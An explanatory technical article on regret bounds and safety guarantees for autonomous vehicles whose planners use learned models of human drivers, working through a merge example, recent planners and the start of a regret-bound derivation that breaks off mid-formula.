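# Safety and regret guarantees for autonomous vehicles that plan around a learned model of human drivers

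## The planning problem and what a guarantee says

In ordinary traffic, an autonomous vehicle has to commit to manoeuvres before it knows what human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do. Many designs therefore include a human model, which is fitted to data and predicts what these road users will do next. A planner then searches for the manoeuvre that would work best if the predictions were correct.

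A learned model's predictions of human drivers are sometimes wrong, and researchers in control engineering and machine learning have developed theory to limit the effects of these errors. A regret bound limits how much performance the vehicle loses compared with a better-informed planner. A safety guarantee limits how often, or under what conditions, the vehicle can collide with someone. A vehicle can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

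### A merge in forty steps

Suppose the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle whose planning is under study) is driving along a slip road at 20 m/s and needs to enter a lane where a human driver is 15 metres behind it, also travelling at 20 m/s. The driver may yield, slowing at 1 m/s², or accelerate at the same rate to close the gap. Over 4 seconds, either choice shifts the human's car by 8 metres relative to an ego vehicle that holds its speed, so the gap grows to 23 metres if the driver yields and shrinks to 7 metres if the driver accelerates. The ego vehicle can merge ahead of the human driver, or slow down and join behind.

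The planner looks 4 seconds ahead in 40 steps of 0.1 second. Researchers test real planners on the same scale with NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, NAVSIM executes one 4-second plan at ten steps a second while the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths. The human driver in such a test therefore never responds to the merge, though a real driver would.

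The state $x(t)$ holds the positions and speeds of both cars at step $t$. The ego vehicle's action $u_A(t)$ is its acceleration and steering, and $u_H(t)$ is the human driver's action. A policy is a rule that turns states into actions. At each step the ego vehicle earns a reward $r$, here a number between 0 and 1 that scores progress, comfort and distance from other cars. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The value function is the total discounted future reward to expect from a given state under a policy $\pi$:

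$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t)) \;\middle|\; x(0)=x\right]$$

*Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) uses this definition for one automated and one human-driven vehicle. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

The horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, here 40. Those steps contain at most $100(1 - 0.99^{40}) \approx 33$ of the possible 100 units of value, so about two thirds of the possible value lies beyond the horizon. To account for it, Wang and colleagues add an estimated value for the state in which the plan ends, weighted by $\gamma^{40} \approx 0.67$. Without that term, a plan could score well even if it ended one metre from the human driver's bumper.

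In model predictive control (MPC), the controller observes the state, obtains predictions for the next $k$ steps, solves for the best sequence of actions, applies only the first and starts again (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*). The ego vehicle thus computes 40 actions, applies the first for a tenth of a second and discards the other 39. Replanning lets the vehicle correct a wrong guess about the driver, though the evidence comes in slowly. Half a second into the merge, an accelerating driver has gained 0.5 m/s and closed the gap by only 12.5 centimetres. The predictions come from the human model, which may supply a single path, a spread of possible paths, or a response to each candidate plan.

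### Regret and its comparators

Regret is how much worse the ego vehicle does than a stated comparator that knows what the vehicle does not. The number means little until one names the comparator. Suppose the merge has these values:

| | Driver yields | Driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 90 | 78 |
| Join behind | 84 | 84 |

A comparator given the driver's choice merges ahead of a yielding driver and behind an accelerating one. An ego vehicle that predicts the wrong choice loses 6 in either case. If the human model's prediction of the driver's acceleration is off by half but the best manoeuvre stays the same, the ego vehicle loses nothing. Prediction error can therefore be large while regret is zero.

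The loss of 6 is a performance gap for one encounter. Wang and colleagues write it as $V^*(x \mid u_H) - V^{\hat\pi}(x)$, where $V^*$ is the best value attainable given what the human driver did, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the planner chose from its predictions. This comparison holds the driver's actions fixed. Policy regret also accounts for how the driver would have reacted to a different plan, which matters once drivers respond to the vehicle.

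Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over $T$ encounters, and average regret is that sum divided by $T$. Papers call both simply "regret". Suppose planner A keeps misjudging one merge in ten, so its expected gap stays at 0.6, while planner B learns, and its expected gap at the $t$-th merge is $6/\sqrt{t}$.

| Merges | A: cumulative | A: average | B: cumulative | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
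| 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 112 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1,191 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 0.6 | 11,991 | 0.012 |

Planner A's average regret is constant, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to $T$. Planner B has what the literature calls "no regret", even though it has lost nearly 12,000 units. The term means only that average regret tends to zero, or equivalently that cumulative regret grows more slowly than $T$ (sublinear regret). After 100 merges, Planner B is still the worse of the two.

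Wang and colleagues define regret as an average. Their upper bound on it includes a prediction-error term that does not contain $T$, so the bound permits behaviour like Planner A's however long the vehicle drives. The actual regret may be smaller than the bound.

A second problem with adding up these value gaps over consecutive 0.1-second steps is that the sum counts the same loss many times, because each value already covers the whole discounted future. Dynamic regret avoids this by comparing total costs over one complete run. Lin and colleagues define it as the worst case of cost(ALG) − cost(OPT) over starting states and true future conditions, where ALG is the controller and OPT is the best trajectory computed with full knowledge of the future. After one mistake, the controller is in a different state from OPT, so comparing their actions step by step would be unfair. Lin and colleagues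 therefore also measure a per-step error, which is the distance between the controller's action and the action a planner that knows the future would take from the same state.

*Generalised Regret Optimal Controller Synthesis for Constrained Systems* (2022) points out that a controller that minimises cumulative dynamic regret does not necessarily achieve sublinear regret. Its regret can still grow in proportion to the length of the task, in which case the average regret per step does not tend to zero.

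Hindsight regret is measured from recorded data. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, keep the human behaviour fixed, find the highest reward any robot action could have earned, and subtract the reward the robot earned. They use the result to identify the mispredictions that mattered. For example, wrongly expecting parked cars to turn may not affect how a robot car drives, but wrongly expecting a stopped truck to move off may cause a collision. The method neither needs nor provides a theorem about future performance.

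In psychology, "regret theory" describes how the anticipated feeling of regret biases a person's choice, which is a different idea from the regret in a regret guarantee. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses regret theory to predict when drivers change lanes.

### Four forms of safety guarantee

Safety guarantees differ in what they count and over what period. They also depend on every assumption used to derive them. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) remark in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

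The strictest guarantee is worst-case, meaning that no collision occurs whatever the human does within stated limits. For example, the European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for automated driving require that when a fully automated vehicle turns into a road and merges with traffic that has priority, the time to collision never falls below a threshold. The threshold is based on an approaching driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². If that driver approaches 6 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, the gap closes by 9 metres during the reaction time and by another 6 during braking, so an initial gap of 15 metres is enough to avoid a collision. The guarantee does not cover a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and therefore needs 21 metres.

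A per-step guarantee limits the probability of an unsafe state at each step separately; planners impose it through what the literature calls a chance constraint. Passengers presumably care more about the probability of a collision at any time during the merge, which is the per-encounter form. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that links them:

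$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe at some step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the per-step probabilities. A limit of 0.001 per step over 40 steps therefore guarantees only a risk of at most 0.04 for the whole merge, or one merge in 25. The true risk may be much lower, since an unsafe state usually lasts for several steps and the sum counts each of them. If all 40 steps were always either unsafe together or safe together, the risk per merge would be at most 0.001. To guarantee 0.001 per merge without knowing how the steps are correlated, a planner has to limit each step to 0.000025. Wachi and colleagues note that the per-encounter constraint is hard to solve directly, and that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

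Many learning methods instead limit the expected total of a safety cost over an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision, although a suitable choice of cost can imply such a limit. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference. An agent can repeatedly take an action that yields one unit of reward and one of damage, or stop. If its expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 each time. The mean damage is then exactly 5, but one episode in six has no damage at all and about one in seven has more than ten units. A policy that always continues exactly five times has the same mean, but its damage does not vary between episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning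 and Constrained MDPs* (2025) observes that requiring safety at every step, for every random outcome, is much harder than limiting an expected total. This may explain why the weaker requirement is so common.

A guarantee on the long-run average is the loosest of the four. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) adjust a robot's caution as it moves among pedestrians and prove that its average loss over $T$ steps stays below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a constant of 20 in the shrinking term, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.012 after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of human behaviour, provided that some sufficiently cautious setting keeps the loss low within a fixed number of steps. These assumptions are weak, but the result controls only the average. In their pedestrian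 example, the controller aims for an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person, and nine readings of 2.3 metres and one of zero would meet that target.

Regulators also use long-run rates. The European Union's rules suggest $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such systems to market. Spread evenly over time, that is about $10^{-10}$ fatalities per 4-second merge, seven orders of magnitude below the 0.001 in the calculation above. The criterion does not directly limit collisions, since not every collision is fatal.

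### Why low regret does not imply safety

If the ego vehicle in the merge example collides about three seconds in, it earns nothing afterwards. The value of that merge is roughly 24, compared with 84 for joining behind, so the collision produces a regret of 60. If one merge in a million ends this way, collisions add 0.00006 to the average regret. Planner A's ordinary misjudgements add 0.6, ten thousand times as much.

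Anyone who tunes a planner by its average regret can end up choosing a human model that causes more collisions. Suppose a new model cuts misjudged merges from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, which lowers average regret by 0.06. The new model would still have lower average regret than the old one if it also raised the collision rate from one in a million to just under one in a thousand.

A regret bound limits the collision rate, provided that the comparator never does worse than the ego vehicle. If every collision adds at least 60 to the total regret, an average regret of 0.6 per merge means at most one collision per hundred merges. To guarantee at most one per billion this way, the average regret would have to be as low as 0.00000006. A planner that sometimes waits needlessly for a yielding driver has a much higher average regret than that.

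*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that raising the penalty for collisions enough to make them rare also makes the total reward highly variable. An accident with probability $p$ and penalty $r$ changes the expected reward by $-pr$, so keeping the probability down to $p$ takes a penalty far larger than $1/p$. But the variance of the total reward grows with $pr^2$. If $p$ is one in a million and the penalty is ten million, the expected reward falls by only 10, but the standard deviation is about 10,000, in a problem where the values otherwise lie between 78 and 90. The learner also needs a million merges, on average, to see one accident. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls the rarity of safety-critical events in driving environments with many variables the root cause of the safety challenge.

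Large penalties also weaken the theoretical guarantee. The prediction-error term in the bound by Wang and colleagues scales with the largest possible value, which is 100 in the merge. A penalty of ten million widens the range of values to about ten million, which makes the bound too loose to rule out anything of interest.

In recorded data, regret can also fail to distinguish a collision from a hard swerve. Nakamura and colleagues compare two simulated scenes. In one, the robot car predicts that a stopped truck will accelerate, starts a lane change and collides. In the other, it swerves hard at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. Hindsight regret is 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve. When they replace rewards with the likelihood of each action under the planner's own preferences, regret is 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. This corrects the ranking of these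 two scenes but does not turn regret into a collision probability.

Regret does constrain some physical behaviour. For linear systems with suitable bounds on the cost of each step, *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that if a linear feedback policy's regret grows no faster than linearly, the policy is asymptotically stable, meaning that the state settles at its target. Stability does not rule out a collision, because a car can hit another while changing lanes and still settle in the centre of its new lane. Where a controller has both a regret bound and a safety guarantee, the proof treats them as two results. The main theorem of *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023), for example, first bounds the regret and then states separately that the state and action stay within their permitted set at all times.

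## How a learned model of human drivers enters the planning loop

A human model can give the planner a fixed forecast, a separate forecast for each candidate plan, a simulated driver with its own goals, or a set of possible drivers with a probability for each. These designs differ mainly in what they assume about the ego vehicle's influence on the human driver. In the merge example, that assumption can determine whether the ego vehicle tries to merge ahead.

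### Fixed and conditioned forecasts

The simplest design predicts first and plans second. The human model takes in the recent positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, usually with a map, and returns one or more future paths for each car. The planner then searches for the best ego plan while these paths stay fixed:

$$\mathbf{u}_A^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_A} R_A(x, \mathbf{u}_A, \hat{\mathbf{u}}_H)$$

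Here $\mathbf{u}_A$ is the ego vehicle's sequence of 40 actions, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$ is the predicted sequence for the human driver, and $R_A$ is the ego vehicle's total reward over the horizon. Since $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$ does not depend on $\mathbf{u}_A$, the design assumes that the driver will do the same thing whatever the ego vehicle does. It makes this assumption whether the prediction comes from a large neural network or is simply that every car will hold its speed.

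A conditioned forecast also takes the candidate ego plan as input. The human model returns a different prediction for each candidate, so $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$ becomes $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H(\mathbf{u}_A)$ in the formula. This design assumes that the driver reacts to the plan and that the model has learned those reactions.

Suppose 40 per cent of drivers in the human's position slow down over the next 4 seconds and the rest accelerate. Using the values given earlier, a planner with this fixed forecast calculates an expected value of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 78 = 82.8 for merging ahead. Merging behind is worth 84, so the ego vehicle starts to slow down. It would merge ahead only if the probability that the human slows down were above one half.

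A planner that conditions its forecasts on the ego vehicle's plan queries the human model twice, once for each candidate plan. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and moves over, the model predicts an 80 per cent chance that the driver yields. If it drops back to join behind the driver, that chance may be only 10 per cent, but this plan has a value of 84 whether or not the driver yields.

| Forecast | Chance of yielding to a merge | Value of merging ahead | Value of joining behind | Chosen plan |
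|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40% | 82.8 | 84 | Join behind |
| Conditioned | 80% | 87.6 | 84 | Merge ahead |

Both vehicles replan every tenth of a second, but they soon face different situations. If the vehicle with the fixed forecast brakes at 2 m/s², after one second it is travelling at 18 m/s and the human driver, still at 20 m/s, is 14 metres behind. The driver sees the car dropping back and has little reason to make room. The next forecast will probably put the chance of yielding even lower, and the planner gets no data on how the driver would have responded if the vehicle had moved over.

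Which planner does better depends on whether the 80 per cent figure is right. If it is, joining behind gives up 3.6 units on average. If only 40 per cent of drivers yield even to a car that moves over, merging ahead loses 1.2 units on average, and in 60 per cent of cases it leaves a gap of 7 metres. Recorded traffic may well push the conditioned forecast too high, because people tend to merge ahead of drivers who have already left them room. Yielding is therefore probably more common in recorded merges than after uninvited ones.

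### The frozen robot problem

Fixed forecasts can also stop a vehicle altogether. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this failure in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds no safe way forward and the robot stands still. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) adds that the robot may instead make unnecessary manoeuvres.

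Growing uncertainty is enough to produce this in the merge example. Suppose the forecast treats the driver's acceleration as constant but unknown, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The standard deviation of the driver's position is then $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$, which is 0.5 metres after one second, 2 metres after two and 8 metres after four. At the end of the horizon, a 95 per cent band extends almost 16 metres either side of the expected position. The human driver is 15 metres back, so merging ahead looks unsafe. If more cars follow at 30-metre intervals, their bands overlap, and no stretch of the lane looks free. The ego vehicle therefore stops at the end of the slip road, even though human drivers routinely merge there.

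Better prediction solves only part of the problem. If the gaps between the cars are 12 metres long and the ego vehicle needs 15, even a perfect forecast of cars that hold their speed shows no room, because a gap would open only after the ego vehicle began to move over. Trautman and Ma's group therefore argue that a robot has to anticipate cooperation, and Trautman concludes from experiments in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that modelling cooperation is critical in dense crowds. Their evidence comes from pedestrians, who can stop within a step or two, while a driver at 20 m/s needs more time and distance to cooperate.

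### A driver who optimises a learned reward

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the driver's reaction into the human model by treating the driver as a planner too. The driver has a reward function $R_H$, typically a weighted sum of features such as progress, lane position and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights under which recorded driving looks close to optimal. The model takes in the current state and a candidate ego plan, and returns the driver's best reply:

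$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_A) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_A, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

To score each candidate plan, the ego vehicle's planner has to predict how the human driver will respond. It does this by finding the response that maximizes the driver's reward. If that reward includes avoiding collisions, the driver's best response to a car moving into their lane is often to brake.

A planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind the driver, while one that anticipates braking merges ahead. Without being programmed to do so, the second planner also blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could change what real people did.

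The formula assumes that the driver sees the ego vehicle's whole plan and responds perfectly. Sadigh and colleagues also use a softer version, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(R_H)$. If the driver is choosing between yielding and accelerating, and yielding is worth one unit more, the chance of yielding is about 73 per cent. If inverse reinforcement learning had returned the same reward at twice the scale, the chance would be 88 per cent. The scale of the learned reward therefore affects how confidently the ego vehicle merges, even when the reward ranks the driver's options correctly.

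*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, describes the arrangement as a leader-follower game. The ego vehicle leads by committing to a plan, and the human driver follows by responding to it. This makes computation easier, but it assumes the driver will adapt to that plan.

A model of a human driver can use a learned reward and still not predict how the driver will respond to the robot car. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) compared three human models in a driving simulator. The first predicts that the driver will keep a constant velocity. The second assumes that the driver optimises a learned reward but believes the robot car will hold its own speed, so the prediction stays fixed while the robot car plans. In the third, the predicted driver responds to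 the robot car's plan. Only the third model predicted that a driver would yield when the robot car edged towards a gap that was too small, but planning with it took about four times as long as planning with the constant-velocity model. Sripathy and colleagues therefore had the car switch to the third model only when the expected gain justified the extra computation, which in this scenario was mainly during the merge.

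### A belief about the driver

Drivers differ, and the ego vehicle can learn something about the one behind it by watching. In the fourth design, the human model contains a driver characteristic $\theta$, a hidden trait such as aggressiveness that shapes how the driver responds. The planner keeps a belief $b_t(\theta)$, which is a probability for each possible value, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation:

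$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(u_H(t) \mid x(t), \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

The output is a forecast for each kind of driver, weighted by the probability that the driver is of that kind. The forecasts can use any of the earlier assumptions about influence.

Suppose the planner starts the merge by assigning equal probability to the other driver yielding and accelerating. After half a second, a yielding driver would be travelling at 19.5 m/s and an accelerating one at 20.5 m/s. The ego vehicle measures the other car's speed as 20.3 m/s. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.5 m/s, this measurement is $\exp(1.2) \approx 3.3$ times as likely if the driver is accelerating than if the driver is yielding. The probability of acceleration rises to 77 per cent, the value of merging ahead falls to about 81, and the ego vehicle drops back.

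Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of only the driver types on the list. A driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle and stays at 20 m/s fits both descriptions equally badly, so the belief remains at 50 per cent however long the ego vehicle observes the driver. Some planners add a reward for actions that reveal more about the driver, such as edging over to see how the driver responds.

In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) have the ego vehicle plan using a belief about whether the other driver is currently a leader or a follower. In their game, a follower picks the action with the best worst-case outcome and so tends to yield, while a leader assumes that the other car will follow. Drivers can change role after seeing what the ego vehicle does. In simulations of two cars approaching an intersection, the human driver began as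 a leader but was fully willing to switch. An ego vehicle that anticipated the switch crossed first in 88 per cent of 1,000 runs, while one that played the ordinary leader-follower game never did.

The result was very sensitive to the planner's estimate of the driver's willingness to switch. With an estimate of 0.98 instead of 1, the ego vehicle crossed first in 79 per cent of runs, and with 0.95 it never did. The planner had to keep the probability of an unsafe state below 2 per cent, which would explain the sudden change, because a 5 per cent chance that the driver will not switch is too high. Overestimating willingness had a milder effect. When the true value was 0.3 and the planner assumed 1, the ego vehicle still crossed first in 78 per cent of runs, without collisions. But these simulated drivers played the same game that the planner used to predict them, and real drivers may play neither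 of the roles in that game.

### The 2019 comparison of human models

By 2019, researchers could either build goals into the human model or fit a neural network to the driver's actions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), compared the two on a simulated merge. A robot car starts ahead of a human driver on a three-lane road, where two trucks block the centre and right lanes. The robot does best by merging left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it makes less progress.

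One planner modelled the human as a driver who optimises a learned reward. Others used a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from recent motion and the robot's plan. Another system used no human model and learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. Swamy and colleagues first trained both kinds of human model on a person driving alone, then added data from encounters.

The reward-based planner merged ahead before it had any data on encounters, because it modeled the human driver as wanting to avoid collisions. The neural-network planner did not learn to merge ahead from encounters in which a robot car drove past at constant velocity. Data from the robot's own drives did not help either, because the robot kept letting the human pass and so never recorded a driver making room for it. The neural-network planner came close to the reward-based planner only when its training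 data included drives by a robot that already had the best plan, and it needed about ten times as much data. The system without a human model needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed worse.

That comparison favoured the reward-based planner because the simulated human followed exactly the rules the planner assumed. Swamy and colleagues then varied the simulated human's behaviour. Some versions overlooked cars in their blind spots, planned only one step ahead or swerved at the slightest sign of a merge, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The networks matched the reward-based planner in most of these cases but did not outperform it.

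The reward-based planner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and forced its way in. This was a poor choice over the planner's horizon of five steps, but it earned more reward than waiting over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction made up for the short horizon. In an earlier version of the task, where the robot approached from behind to make the driver move aside, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues warn that in other settings wrong predictions and a short horizon could make the plan worse together, and they expect networks to perform better eventually if they have enough of the right data. They also scored the planners by reward, which is a weak test of whether it is safe to push in front of an aggressive driver.

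### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Newer models of human drivers can learn how drivers make room for one another from large collections of recorded traffic, so the autonomous vehicle doesn't have to gather every example itself. SMART, one such model, cuts motion into short segments and predicts each car's next segment from everything that has happened so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. To condition the forecast on a candidate plan, the planner replaces the autonomous vehicle's predicted segments with those of the plan. The model then uses the plan's segments to predict the other cars' later segments.

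*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) puts SMART inside a sampling-based form of MPC. At each step the controller draws many random variations on its current plan and groups similar ones. For one plan from each group, SMART generates several possible futures for the surrounding cars. The controller estimates the probability of a collision, adds a penalty for it to each variation's objective value, and averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with lower values.

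Mustafa and colleagues tested this planner on simulated on-ramp merges, with 20 runs for each method, against simpler planners that also used SMART. It had no collisions and took 8.3 seconds on average. With fixed forecasts, the ego vehicle took 11.5 seconds and collided in two runs. Three simpler kinds of conditioned planner avoided this hesitation but collided in three, four and five runs, which Mustafa and colleagues attribute to overestimating how cooperative other drivers would be. Twenty runs is a small sample, so a planner with a true collision rate of 14 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 20 without a collision. In a second scenario, merging into an adjacent lane, the full method succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 37.5 per cent with fixed forecasts, although the published rates fit 16 runs better than the stated 20.

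Generating a forecast for every candidate plan is slow. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) assume that other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's general intention, such as an early lane change, and hardly at all to its exact path. Their planner looks 4 seconds ahead in 40 steps, as in the merge example. It starts with five rough plans, generates one forecast conditioned on each, and then refines the plans while keeping the forecasts fixed. This lets it try 1,200 candidates with only five forecasts. A penalty keeps each plan close to its rough version, since the forecast may not hold for a very different one. Without the penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than 6 points out of 100.

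Distelzweig and colleagues also replaced the conditioned forecasts and left the rest of the planner alone. The overall score, again out of 100, changed as follows:

| Replacement | Hard mixed scenarios | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned but fixed forecast | +0.14 | −4.36 |
| Constant velocity | −1.24 | −3.79 |

Conditioning helped only in the 30 lane-change scenarios, where the ego vehicle needs other drivers to react. The planner had no at-fault collisions in these scenarios with any of the forecasts, but conditioning improved the ego vehicle's progress compared with the learned fixed forecast. The planner is also still slow. Based on the reported timings, one planning cycle takes about 0.24 seconds even with the five plans in parallel, more than twice the 0.1-second step.

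Fixed forecasts remain in use on real roads partly because of computing time. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in Las Vegas of a planner from the self-driving company Motional. The planner searches a tree of possible speed changes over the next 8 seconds, using only the most likely forecast for each surrounding car. This search takes about 10 milliseconds. A second model, trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks the most human-like of 100 candidate plans.

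The safety driver took over for safety reasons 15 times in 268 autonomous miles, or once every 17.9 miles. The same tree search without the second model needed a takeover every 7.7 miles, and an earlier Motional planner with a rule-based safety filter needed one every 6.8. None of the 15 takeovers involved a car cutting in or a failure to keep a distance from the car ahead. Takeovers depend on the safety driver's judgement, and when Tomov and colleagues replayed them in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. The planner controls only speed along the current lane, so it can brake for a driver who merges in front of it but cannot merge itself. It therefore rarely depends on other drivers making room.

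### How drivers respond to yielding and assertive vehicles

Conditioned forecasts and models of responsive drivers are useful only if people react to what an autonomous vehicle does. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) studied this with 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*. The drivers met three kinds of autonomous vehicle at a four-way intersection. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated how people negotiate with each other.

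| Autonomous vehicle | Trials | Human driver crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 151 |
| Imitates people | 200 | 116 |
| Never yields | 195 | 10 |

In 48 trials, people let the vehicle go first even though it was yielding. In ten trials, they crossed ahead of a vehicle that was not going to yield.

Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a response map for each situation, a linear formula that predicts the driver's braking or acceleration from 3 seconds of both cars' positions, assuming a reaction delay of half a second. With braking and acceleration measured on a scale from −1 to 1, the mean squared error was below 1 for all 31 maps. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a formula that always predicted zero would have an error of at most 1, but the maps do differ in plausible ways. In one scenario, drivers braked when the yielding or imitating vehicle came close but accelerated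 when the never-yielding vehicle did, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. In another, where neither car clearly had right of way, drivers set off early against the yielding vehicle and held back for the other two.

A model of human drivers fitted to encounters with a cautious vehicle can be wrong about how the same drivers respond to an assertive one. An error rate measured with one planner may therefore no longer hold after the planner is changed.

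## A regret bound for Gaussian prediction errors and known dynamics

Wang and colleagues derive a formula that relates a human model's prediction error to the ego vehicle's loss of performance, which can't be determined from the error rate alone. The formula gives an upper bound on average regret based on the typical prediction error, the horizon and the accuracy of the planner's value estimates. It has serious problems, but the derivation is worth knowing because other bounds for planning with learned models follow similar steps.

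### One driver, known dynamics and Gaussian errors

The setting has one ego vehicle, one human driver and a planner that looks $L$ steps ahead. In the linear case, the state of the two cars changes according to

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B_A\,u_A(t) + B_H\,u_H(t)$$

The planner knows the matrices $A$, $B_A$ and $B_H$ exactly, which is what "known dynamics" means. In the merge example, it knows how its own braking changes its speed and how the driver's acceleration changes the gap, and a wet road never surprises it. What it lacks is the driver's action, which the human model predicts with a Gaussian error:

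$$\hat u_H(t) = u_H(t) + \varepsilon(t), \qquad \varepsilon(t) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The mean $\mu$ is the model's bias. If $\mu$ is 0.2 m/s², the model predicts accelerations that are 0.2 m/s² too high on average. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the errors scatter around that bias.

The planner adds an estimated value for the final state of the plan, $\hat V(x(L))$, which comes from a learned value function. This estimate also has errors, so the bound has to cover them as well as the errors in predicting the driver.

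Wang and colleagues also bound the regret of the human driver, whom they model as deciding with limited rationality.

### How prediction errors compound

Subtracting the true state from the predicted one removes the ego vehicle's actions, which are the same in both. The state error $e$ then follows

$$e(l+1) = A\,e(l) + B_H\,\varepsilon(l), \qquad e(0)=0$$

Each step carries the old error forward and adds a new one. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number and $A = B_H = 1$, the error after $l$ steps is the sum of $l$ prediction errors. If these are independent, the sum has mean $l\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{l}\,\sigma$, so bias builds up faster than scatter.

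In the merge, a constant bias of 0.1 m/s² puts the driver's predicted position off by 0.8 metres after 4 seconds. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at each of the 40 steps give a position error with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 metres, because the errors largely cancel. An error of 1 m/s² that lasted the whole 4 seconds would give 8 metres, as in the frozen robot example. Assuming independence therefore makes the calculated position error much smaller, but the assumption is doubtful for drivers. A driver who accelerates when the model expects them to yield usually keeps accelerating for a while.

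The general version of this calculation needs a measure of how fast the dynamics spread nearby states apart. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most $K$ times that distance. $K$ is thus a limit on how steep the function is. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a model's one-step error is at most $\Delta$, its error after $n$ steps is at most

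$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

where $K$ is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the learned model. Over 40 steps the multiplier is about 10 for $K = 0.9$, exactly 40 for $K = 1$ and about 121 for $K = 1.05$. The formula remains in use for learned models of all kinds, and *ATLAS* (2026) proves nearly the same result for a model that predicts compressed representations of the world.

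One way to limit compounding errors is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) presents a model that predicts the state several steps ahead directly from the current state and the planned actions. Models of human drivers that output a whole 4-second path do something similar. Their errors need not grow step by step as the recursion describes, but misjudging a driver's intention can still make the entire path wrong.

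### From state errors to lost value

A one-metre error in the driver's predicted position causes no loss of value when the gap is 60 metres but a large loss when the gap is two metres. To convert state errors into lost value, the proof needs a distance between the predicted and true state distributions, and a limit on how fast value changes with the state.

Wang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

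$$W(p,q) = \inf \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - Y \rVert$$

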